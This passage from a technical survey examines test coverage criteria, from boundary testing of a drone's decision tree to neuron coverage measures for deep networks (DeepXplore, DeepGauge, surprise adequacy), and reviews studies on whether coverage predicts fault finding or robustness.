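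Howden's definition implies that one test can stand for a whole path if any fault on the path would make the program fail on every input that follows it. Whether this holds depends on the type of error. Howden used the term "computation error" for cases where the input follows the right path but the program produces the wrong result. If the programmer typed "continue" where the drone should return home, every input on that path gets the wrong action, and any one of them exposes the fault. One test per path therefore catches all the computation errors in a tree whose leaves are fixed actions.

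One test per path may not be enough if the program calculates its result. Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, give the example of a program that should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It correctly returns *a* when *a* is larger, but otherwise returns −*a* instead of *b*. Two tests, one with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 and the other with *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, cover both paths and correctly return 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, the program returns −2 instead of 5.

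The mistyped battery threshold is a domain error, which sends some inputs down the wrong path. White and Cohen (1980) proposed looking for such errors at the boundaries between paths. The tester reads the threshold from the code, here 10%, and tests at 10.0% and 9.9%. At 10.0% the drone fails to land when it should, which exposes the fault. If both tests had passed, the correct threshold would be above 9.9% and no higher than 10.0%. The test at exactly 10.0% also shows whether the programmer confused "below" with "at or below".

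Testing at the boundaries need not take any more tests. If the code has the right thresholds, these four cover every path and check both numbers:

| Battery | Pad | Wind | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | clear | any | land on the pad |
| 19.9% | blocked | any | land in a field |
| 20.0% | any | 12.1 m/s | return home |
| 20.0% | any | 12.0 m/s | continue |

A check that depends on two readings needs a third test. If the minimum battery level rises steadily with distance from home, the boundary is a sloping line on a graph of battery against distance. White, Cohen and Zeil place two tests on the line and a third just off it, between the other two. If all three pass, any remaining error in that stretch of the boundary is smaller than the distance between the third test and the line. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and the number of checks on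 the path.

Their proof assumes that the boundaries are straight, that neighbouring paths produce different results and that no input gets the right result by following the wrong path. The drone's tree satisfies these conditions, since each numerical check compares one reading with one number and every leaf has a different action. If two neighbouring leaves had the same action, a misplaced boundary between them would do no harm. The proof also assumes that no check is missing, which boundary tests cannot verify because a missing check has no boundary in the code.

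To recognize that the test at 10.0% battery has failed, a person has to know the correct action there. Someone who knows that can also find the fault by reading the tree. Every input on a path gets the same action, so the path's checks and final action fully describe what the drone will choose to do there. Comparing the tree with the specification would show that 10% should be 20% before anyone ran a test.

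## Neuron coverage from DeepXplore to later measures

A person can find a mistyped threshold by reading the drone's tree, but a neural network has no written checks to read. Some researchers instead count the neurons that a test suite activates. They argue that each neuron responds to some feature of the input, so a suite that leaves most neurons inactive leaves most of what the network has learned untested.

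A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The most popular activation function, ReLU, turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the previous one.

### What DeepXplore counts

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with their testing tool, DeepXplore. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*. For a test suite *T* and a network with a set of neurons *N*,

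NCov(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|,

where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x* and the vertical bars count the members of a set. The paper prints the formula with "for all *x*", which would count only neurons that every test activates, but its experiments count a neuron as soon as one test activates it.

To explain why inactive neurons matter, Pei and colleagues describe a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it, because few pictures contain red noses. But a picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons without any picture of a clown, so the example supports testing unusual combinations of neurons more than it supports neuron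 coverage.

There is some evidence that the neurons an image activates reflect what it shows. In LeNet-5, a network of 268 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

Pei and colleagues also compared neuron coverage with code coverage. They used 15 networks with about 132,000 neurons between them, three for each of five datasets, and ran ten random test inputs through each:

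| Dataset | Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | read handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| ImageNet | recognize objects in photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Udacity | steer a car from camera images | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | detect malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Drebin | detect malicious Android apps | 100% | 10.0–28.6% |

Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network. The table confirms that code coverage is useless for this purpose, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is useful. The experiment used a threshold of 0.75, and for some networks they first rescaled each layer's outputs to range from 0 to 1. A lower threshold would have produced higher scores from the same ten inputs.

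### Searching for disagreement

Labelling thousands of test images by hand is expensive, so DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. If two networks steer a car left and a third steers it right, at least one is probably wrong. The search starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class *c* and works as follows:

1. Choose one network *j* at random, and a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet.
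2. Calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the sum below.
3. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises the sum fastest.
4. Repeat until network *j* disagrees with the others, then keep the input as a test.

The sum is

Σ<sub>*k*≠*j*</sub> *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)[*c*] − λ<sub>1</sub>·*F*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)[*c*] + λ<sub>2</sub>·*f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*),

where *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c* and *f*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network *j* away from the class while holding the others to it. The third term pushes the inactive neuron towards its threshold. The settings λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> determine how much each aim counts.

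DeepXplore limits how it changes inputs so that they stay realistic. For images, it can change the overall brightness, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but cannot remove any, so that the app still works.

DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs per network and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that made the networks disagree. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, and it works poorly when the networks are nearly identical. When the training sets of two LeNet-1 networks differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

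These results come from the search as a whole. To find out what the coverage term adds, Pei and colleagues ran the search on MNIST three times with the term and three times without it:

| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with | Disagreements found, without → with | Average distance from the starting image, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
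| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Trying to activate new neurons reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues reply that the raw count is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. They prefer the last column, which they call diversity. Their objection is fair, but diversity measures how far each test has moved from its own starting image. A hundred images that all became much darker would score well and might still expose only one weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether the coverage term led to more kinds of fault.

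### How quickly the score reaches 100%

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, object to neuron coverage because a few inputs from the training data can activate every neuron. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, credits Sun and colleagues with an experiment in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. In Sekhon's own experiments, two inputs were enough for full coverage of LeNet-1, because most images activated all its neurons. The search kept finding errors long after coverage was complete.

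The threshold explains much of the difference between these results and the low scores in DeepXplore's table. Sekhon counted a neuron as covered if its output was above 0. With the threshold at 0.75, Pei and colleagues reached 57.7% on LeNet-1 using all 10,000 MNIST test images. The definition of neuron coverage doesn't specify a threshold, so the same kind of network can appear fully tested after two inputs or just over half tested after 10,000.

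Sekhon also reports that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of neurons across three LeNet networks at a threshold of 0, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid saturation. The figure equals the average of Pei and colleagues' three MNIST results at a threshold of 0.75, so it was probably measured at that threshold.

### A drone with two neurons

A very small network shows what a complete score can miss. Suppose that the delivery drone uses a network to decide whether to continue its flight. Its inputs are the battery level *b* and the wind *w*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where *w* = 0.6 stands for 12 m/s. The network has two neurons:

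- *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *b* − 0.2), which is active when the battery is above 20%.
- *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *w* − 0.6), which is active when the wind is above 12 m/s.

The drone continues if *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> is above 0. It should continue only if the battery is sufficient and the wind does not exceed 12 m/s.

| *b* | *w* | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> | Continues? | Correct? |
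|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | yes | no |

The first test passes and activates both neurons, so it alone achieves 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. A more demanding tester could count activation patterns, which record whether each neuron is on or off for an input. Two neurons have four possible patterns, and the first four tests cover them all and pass. In the last row, the drone flies on in a wind of 14 m/s with both neurons active, the same pattern as in the first row.

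Every input that reaches a given leaf of the written tree gets that leaf's action, but inputs with the same activation pattern share only a formula for the score. When both neurons are on, the score is *b* − 2*w* + 1, so a high battery level can outweigh a dangerous wind. With a full battery, the drone would continue in any wind below 20 m/s. The line where the score equals 0 divides the inputs with this pattern in half. The drone correctly stops on one side of the line and wrongly continues on the other.

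The pattern with the fault contains 32% of all possible inputs, and the drone is wrong on half of those. If a tester picks one random input from each pattern, the suite has a 50% chance of exposing the fault. Four inputs chosen at random from the whole range also have a 50% chance (1 − 0.84<sup>4</sup>), so covering every pattern does not make the suite more likely to expose this fault.

A tester who knew the formula could do better by testing near the line, as White and Cohen proposed for programs. At *b* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.8, for example, the score is just above 0 and the drone continues in a 16 m/s wind, which anyone who knew the 12 m/s limit would easily recognize as a fault.

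Larger networks have the same structure if they use ReLU. Sun and colleagues point out that once an input fixes which neurons are on, the remaining calculation is linear. They compare covering every on/off pattern to path coverage, and the comparison holds for the number of cases to cover. A network of *n* neurons can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, which is about 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> for LeNet-1's 52 neurons, although many of them may be impossible. Even a tester who covered every possible pattern would have tried only one input from each.

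### Finer counts for each neuron

Most later measures were designed to count more items than there are neurons but fewer than there are patterns. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with each neuron's normal range, from its lowest to its highest output on the training data. It proposed five measures, three based on this range and two on which neurons are the most active in each layer. The table gives its results for LeNet-4, first with the 10,000 MNIST test images and then with 10,000 adversarial examples added. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

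| Measure | What it counts | Test images | With adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | share of sections reached when each normal range is cut into *k* equal sections (here 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | share of the regions below and above the normal ranges that some test reached | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | share of neurons that some test drove above their normal range | 13.5% | 27.7% |
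| Top-*k* neuron coverage | share of neurons that were among the *k* most active in their layer for some test (here *k* = 1) | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Top-*k* neuron patterns | number of different combinations of most active neurons across the layers (here *k* = 1) | 787 | 1,395 |

The first measure is meant to be finer-grained than "on" or "off", and the next two give credit for inputs unlike anything in training. Ma and colleagues infer from the increases that a test suite with higher coverage is more likely to expose defects.

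The comparison doesn't establish this, because the second suite is also twice as large. If a neuron's output were equally likely to fall in any of its 10,000 sections, 10,000 ordinary images would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 would reach about 86%. Some of the increase for LeNet-4 must come from size alone, and only a comparison with 10,000 extra ordinary images would show how much. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) make the related complaint in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that earlier evaluations had linked adversarial examples to higher coverage but had not tried using coverage to guide actual testing.

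Some of the lists also cannot be completed. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than 0, so if it output 0 for some training input, no test can reach the region below its normal range. This is consistent with the results for LeNet-4's 148 neurons, where the percentages imply that the adversarial examples added 21 regions above the normal ranges and none below.

The pattern count has the opposite problem on large networks. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns. Almost any new photograph raises the count, so it measures little more than the number of tests.

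Dividing each neuron's range more finely does not expose the drone's fault either. A tester could divide the range of *h*<sub>1</sub>, from 0 to 0.8, and the range of *h*<sub>2</sub>, from 0 to 0.4, into four sections each. Four tests in a light wind, with the battery at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, cover every section of *h*<sub>1</sub>. Four more with the battery at 10% and the wind at 13, 15, 17 and 19 m/s cover every section of *h*<sub>2</sub>. All eight tests pass. However many sections the tester uses, tests chosen this way can cover them all without ever combining a good battery with a strong wind.

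### Adapting MC/DC to pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues wanted to test how neurons affect each other. They adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show each condition changing a decision by itself. A neuron becomes a decision, and the neurons that feed it from the previous layer become its conditions. Each target is a pair of connected neurons, and covering it takes two inputs. A neuron may change between the two inputs by switching on or off, which Sun and colleagues call a sign change, or by changing its value substantially without switching. This gives four criteria:

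| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | switches |
| Value-sign | changes value only | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | changes value only |
| Value-value | changes value only | changes value only |

All four criteria require that the other neurons in the earlier layer do not switch. The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. For large networks, the criteria can use groups of neurons instead of single ones, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) uses groups in its evaluation.

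For the drone, we can treat the final choice as the decision and the two neurons as its conditions. Three of the earlier tests then complete sign-sign coverage. Going from (0.1, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.3) switches on *h*<sub>1</sub> and makes the drone continue. Going from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.9) switches on *h*<sub>2</sub> and makes it stop. All three tests pass, so they don't reveal the fault. The second comparison would not satisfy the original idea behind MC/DC, since *h*<sub>1</sub> also falls from 0.7 to 0.1, but sign-sign coverage allows this because *h*<sub>1</sub> stays on.

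Value-sign coverage would expose the fault. It requires two inputs with the same activation pattern but different decisions, and only the pattern with both neurons on contains such a pair. In any such pair, one input makes the drone continue in a strong wind. The criterion works here because every change of decision within a pattern is a mistake in this network. In a larger network, both decisions may be correct for different inputs within a single pattern, so a pair could satisfy the criterion without exposing a fault.

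Sun and colleagues tested their criteria on ten small MNIST networks, each at least 97% accurate. To find each pair of test inputs, they held part of the activation pattern fixed, which made that part of the network linear, and solved the resulting equations in about a second or less. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the pairs were adversarial examples. They also report that a few of the harmless inputs from the same experiment were enough for high neuron coverage, so a test suite could score well on that measure without exposing any of these errors.

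These percentages don't isolate the effect of the criterion, because the search also tried to minimize the difference between the two inputs, and Sun and colleagues counted two nearly identical images with different labels as a bug. Their list of neuron pairs is also much longer than a list of neurons, since two adjacent layers with 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs. Keeping only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples.

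Sekhon's proposal groups two neurons in one layer with a third in the next. For every two of the three, the tests must produce all four combinations of on and off. The drone's network has 12 such combinations if its final score serves as the third neuron, and the four passing tests produce 10 of them. The missing two are "strong wind, continue", which would reveal the fault, and "low battery, continue", which is impossible in this network. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such triplets, and after 550 guided tests the average coverage of three LeNet networks was only 31%.

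### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue that counting neurons does little to identify which individual inputs are worth testing. Under *k*-multisection coverage, for example, any input that keeps every neuron within its normal range reaches one section per neuron and scores 1/*k*. They propose measuring how surprising an input is, meaning how much the network's internal response to it differs from its responses to the training data.

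They record the outputs of the chosen neurons as a list of numbers, which they call an activation trace. One version of surprise estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer traces score higher. The other version is for networks that sort inputs into classes. It divides two distances:

surprise = *a* / *b*,

where *a* is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network has chosen, and *b* is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. A high ratio means that the input is far from familiar examples of its class compared with the gap between classes.

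Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit *U* into equal buckets and measures the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that, unlike branch coverage, it has no natural finite set of targets, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a high surprise value for a network that recognizes animals, but it would be a pointless test. The tester must therefore choose *U*, and the score depends on that choice.

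Surprise values separated adversarial examples from ordinary images almost perfectly on MNIST and very well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Retraining networks on inputs with a wider range of surprise values improved their accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. These results support using surprise to detect unusual inputs and choose new training data, but they do not show that filling every bucket finds more faults.

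If the drone's training data were the four correct tests, its mistake would not look surprising. The faulty input (0.9, 0.7) has the trace (0.7, 0.1), which is 0.1 away from the familiar trace (0.7, 0) of a drone that rightly continued. The nearest trace of a drone that stopped is 0.67 from that familiar trace, so the surprise is 0.1/0.67, or about 0.15. With the battery at 50% and a light wind, the drone is right to continue, but the surprise is higher, about 0.6. Four training examples are far too few for a realistic network, but they illustrate how a wrong decision can lie close to correct ones.

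### Paths of influential neurons

*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection, that activating one more neuron may not affect the network's decision. Other researchers had already questioned whether the existing measures were related to finding defects at all. Neuron path coverage, the measure proposed in the paper, counts only neurons that contribute to the decision.

Xie and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that works backwards from the network's final score and divides it among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions. In each layer, they select neurons in descending order of positive contribution until the selected neurons account for more than a set share of the score. The selected neurons from each layer form the input's critical decision path. For each class, they group the training inputs' paths into a few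 clusters, then merge each cluster into one typical path.

The method then compares each test with the typical paths for the class the network chose. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons the two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. If the test's path has neurons 1, 2 and 3 in some layer and the typical path has 2, 3 and 4, the similarity is 2/4. Structure-based coverage divides the range of similarity into buckets and counts how many the tests reach. With 10 classes, 4 clusters per class, 5 layers and 200 buckets, there are 40,000 targets. A second version, activation-based coverage, uses the distance between the neurons' outputs instead of the overlap.

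The paths appear to matter to the network's decisions. In one network for CIFAR-10, they contained about 18% of the neurons in each layer. Setting those neurons to 0 changed every prediction on the training data, while setting all the others to 0 changed only 0.1% of the predictions. Earlier measures had weaker evidence of a link to the network's decisions.

But the targets are degrees of resemblance to typical paths, whereas a program either follows a listed path or does not. A complete score would need tests at every level of similarity in every layer, including inputs that the network places in a class for reasons that barely resemble those it learned. Some of those inputs may not exist, and the method provides no way to tell which.

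### Measures based on inputs and attention

Other researchers measure coverage of the inputs rather than of the network's neurons. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's input distribution coverage trains a second network, a variational autoencoder, to summarize realistic inputs with a small set of numbers. It divides the range of each number into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the tests include. Unrealistic inputs don't count, which addresses a weakness of measures that reward extreme activations. Because the measure doesn't depend on the network under test, the same test suite would get the same score for two networks with different faults. The score also depends on how well the second network has captured the features that matter.

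Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of deep networks published between October 2017 and April 2025. The measures in these papers cover internal states, the range of inputs and the range of outputs. Researchers use them to judge a finished test suite, generate new inputs, and choose which inputs people should label. The open problems Guo and colleagues list include how structural coverage relates to the aims of testing and whether the methods work for other tasks and kinds of model.

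Neuron coverage measures need adapting for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others, so a count of active neurons leaves out much of what varies between inputs. *White-box Testing of NLP Models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (2022) proposes a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise these layers. Using it to select tests shrank existing suites of language tests by more than 60% on average while keeping the tests that failed.

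## Whether neuron coverage predicts fault finding in image classifiers

Neuron coverage helps a tester only if test suites that score higher also find more faults. Researchers have checked this mostly on image classifiers and on a few networks that steer cars. They usually found a weak link or none, although some coverage measures did better under particular conditions. The results are hard to compare because one study may count every misclassified image as a fault, while another counts groups of similar mistakes or measures something else.

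### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Four classify handwritten digits from MNIST, two classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and two steer a car from camera images. Every suite started as 100 ordinary images, with equal numbers from each class. The suites were all the same size, so size could not distort the comparison as it had in Inozemtseva and Holmes's pooled results for Java.

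They then altered the images with one of two adversarial attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the network's error as far as it can without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify the image, with no fixed limit on the size of the change.

These attacks do not normally change neuron coverage much, so Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that raises it. With this term, the CW attack minimizes

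α·*L*(*h*(*x* + δ), *y*) + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σ<sub>*l*</sub> div(out<sub>*l*</sub>(*x* + δ), *U*),

where *x* is the original image, δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The loss *L* falls as the network's answer *h*(*x* + δ) moves away from the correct label *y*. The last part measures how far the outputs of each layer *l* are from *U*, a pattern in which all the neurons respond equally. Minimizing it pulls every neuron towards the average, so that some inactive neurons begin to respond. The setting λ determines how much this matters, and ranged from 0 to 100,000.

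A suite's defect score was the share of its altered images that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering angles into 25 intervals of 2° so that they could use the same score. They measured neuron coverage at four thresholds, which gave 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. These are the correlations between coverage and defects at a threshold of 0.2:

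| Network | Task | Neurons | CW | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | digits | 478 | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| FCNet10 | digits | 3,206 | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| Conv1DNet | digits | 35,410 | none | −0.37 |
| Conv2DNet | digits | 15,230 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| ResNet56 | photographs | 532,490 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | 563,210 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| DAVE2 | steering | 82,669 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| DAVE2-N | steering | 82,669 | none | −0.10 |

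Harel-Canada and colleagues called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Eight were undefined, probably because the attack fooled the network equally often in every suite.

Both strong positive results come from FCNet10 under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With the threshold at 0, the same network and attack gave −0.67. A tester could conclude that coverage is a good or bad guide to defects depending on the threshold, which the definition of neuron coverage does not specify.

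The attacks also became less successful as the coverage term gained weight, fooling the network on an average of 65% of images when λ was 0, 53% when it was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000. Some decline is to be expected when a search has two aims. DeepXplore's search likewise found fewer disagreements when it also tried to activate new neurons. Both results suggest that a tester who wants failures gains nothing by also trying to raise coverage, though neither shows that a suite that happens to have high coverage is bad.

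### Strange images and too many eights

A failure is of little use if no real camera could produce the image. To measure realism, Harel-Canada and colleagues used two standard scores for computer-generated images. The Inception Score is higher when each image clearly shows one kind of thing and the set shows many kinds. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of two sets of images and is higher when the altered images look less like the originals. The researchers left out the digit networks because neither score suits plain digits on a blank background.

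Two scores for each of the remaining four networks again gave 64 results. Only one showed a strong correlation between higher coverage and more realistic images, while 44 linked higher coverage to less realistic images. One pair of suites had similar coverage, 0.29 and 0.33, but the first had an FID of 0.10 and the second, whose images were visibly noisier, had an FID of 2.96.

They also wanted a suite to draw a wide range of answers from the network. They measured this with an evenness score from ecology, where it describes how evenly a habitat is divided among species:

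evenness = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log *p*<sub>*k*</sub> / log |*C*|,

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of images that the network puts in class *k* and |*C*| is the number of classes. The score is 1 if the network uses every class equally often and 0 if it gives the same answer every time.

The 64 correlations between coverage and evenness do not by themselves support Harel-Canada and colleagues' conclusion that raising coverage biases a network's answers. Only 21 were negative, while 39 were positive, though most of those were weak and only 3 were strong.

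Their better evidence is an experiment with 300 digit images, 30 from each class, all of which Conv2DNet had classified correctly. After they altered the images to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as 8s. Unaltered 8s tend to activate the most neurons in this network, and 6s the fewest. A search can therefore raise coverage by making images look more like 8s, which adds little variety to the tests.

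The same analysis of suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, an earlier tool that alters driving images, produced only one strong correlation that favoured coverage, which was with evenness. Many of the images these tools generated were completely white but were still labelled with the original scene's steering angle. No driver could tell which way to turn from a white image, so a wrong answer on one provides no information about the network.

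Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to count neurons. Pictures of what activates individual neurons show that one neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars, so a tester who has activated it does not know which of these the suite has tried. Even if each neuron stood for one feature, a single photograph of a vehicle beside a stop sign would cover both the vehicle neuron and the stop-sign neuron, so the suite could leave out every scene that has only one of the two and still cover both neurons.

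Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and make no claim about causes. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal when generating tests.

### Why earlier results looked better

Even if coverage is a poor guide, the early tools did find thousands of errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) suggest that this was mostly because the tools searched for adversarial examples. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures define, whereas ordinary images were very sparse. A search for errors would therefore find them wherever it looked, including in regions that no test had covered. DeepXplore searched for disagreement between networks as well as for coverage, so its success does not show that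 coverage was responsible.

A second line of early evidence, from DeepGauge, was that adding adversarial examples to a suite raised its coverage, but this also doubled the number of images. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, ran the missing comparison on LeNet-5. They measured *k*-multisection coverage, one of DeepGauge's measures:

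| Test suite | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary digits | 61.53% |
| the same, with 5,000 adversarial examples added | 65.87% |
| the same, with 5,000 more ordinary digits added | 68.77% |

Enlarging the test suite with more ordinary digits raised this network's neuron coverage by 7.2 percentage points. Adding adversarial examples raised it by only 4.3 points, although that rise had seemed to show that coverage was sensitive to errors.

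### When coverage does go with errors

Yan and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with ten pairs of networks and datasets. Most of the networks handle images, but one recognizes spoken words and another sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The networks' accuracy ranges from 71% to 99%. Yan and colleagues counted any input that the network got wrong as an error. Their main score was the share of errors in the test suite, and they controlled for suite size.

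Their conclusions are more favourable to coverage than those of earlier studies. Surprise coverage, which measures how widely the tests vary in their distance from the training data, rose with the share of errors but not with the number of classes in the suite. Neuron coverage and three related measures correlated positively with errors when each suite drew on only a tenth of the classes, but not when the suites included every class.

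Differences between classes may explain this. Two images of the same digit activate mostly the same neurons. By Pei and colleagues' figures for LeNet-5, adding a second 7 to a suite with one 7 covers about 10 more neurons, while adding a first 3 covers about 38 more. Neuron coverage therefore depends heavily on which classes the suite includes, as Yan and colleagues also found. A suite that contains every class already covers most of the easily activated neurons, so a misread image may add no more coverage than a correctly read one. Within a single class, unusual images affect the score more.

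Yan and colleagues' advice for a ten-class network amounts to starting a coverage-guided search from images of one class at a time. This is a much narrower use of coverage than judging whether a whole test suite is good enough. Surprise coverage seems more helpful for finding errors, but a tester would have to make sure separately that the suite includes every class.

A single weakness in a network can produce hundreds of misread images, so counting each one can overstate the number of faults. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by grouping similar misread images and counting each group as one fault. They studied five networks on four datasets and compared coverage with three measures of how varied the input images were. The best of these measures represents each image's features as a vector and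 calculates the volume the vectors span. It was a much better guide to the number of faults than coverage and was faster to calculate.

Like input distribution coverage, this measure doesn't depend on the network, so it cannot show where a particular network is weak. Testers can still use it to spread their tests over more of the situations in which some network might fail, which can increase the number of fault groups they find. An image that repeats a known weakness increases neither the measure nor the number of fault groups.

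### Finding different defects

A tester could also skip coverage and use a gradient-based attack such as PGD, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. In 2020, S. Yan and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the ten-pair comparison, found that such attacks were better than coverage-guided searches at finding defects, meaning altered images that the network gets wrong. The attacks also produced better images for retraining the network to be more robust.

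Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study, adding a larger network and a dataset of higher-resolution images. They reached the same conclusion about which method was more effective, but also examined a result in coverage's favour: retraining a network on images from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found.

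S. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to coverage-guided searches being able to alter an image in ways that a gradient-based attack cannot. But when Yang and colleagues restricted the searches to changes that both methods could make, retraining still failed to repair the defects. So a tester who relied only on the stronger attack would miss some weaknesses. It is less clear that the coverage score itself helps a search find these defects, since random changes of the same kinds might also reveal them.

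### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured robustness instead of counting faults. Robustness here means how much an attacker has to change an input before the network changes its answer. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it once on the results of each attack. This gave them 100 networks and took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

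They then ran the standard test images through every network. If coverage indicates quality, networks with higher coverage on these images should be more robust. Instead, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one estimate of robustness, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with another. The only positive result was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for a measure that counts neurons driven above their normal range.

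This is little help in choosing tests, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same test suite. A tester has one network and must choose between suites, and that choice doesn't change how fragile the network is.

Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment is closer to the tester's problem. For each retrained network, they compared how much the adversarial examples had raised the test suite's coverage with how much retraining had improved robustness. Only one measure showed a correlation, and that correlation was negative. They suggest that repairing a program and retraining a network are too different for the analogy to hold. A programmer who fixes a bug leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining can change all of a network's weights and in effect produce a new network.

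The results also varied with network design. Networks from the GoogLeNet family, which tend to have wider layers, often gave correlations opposite in sign to those of other networks. A measure that works on one design may therefore need to be checked again before it is used on another.

### A score built from covariance

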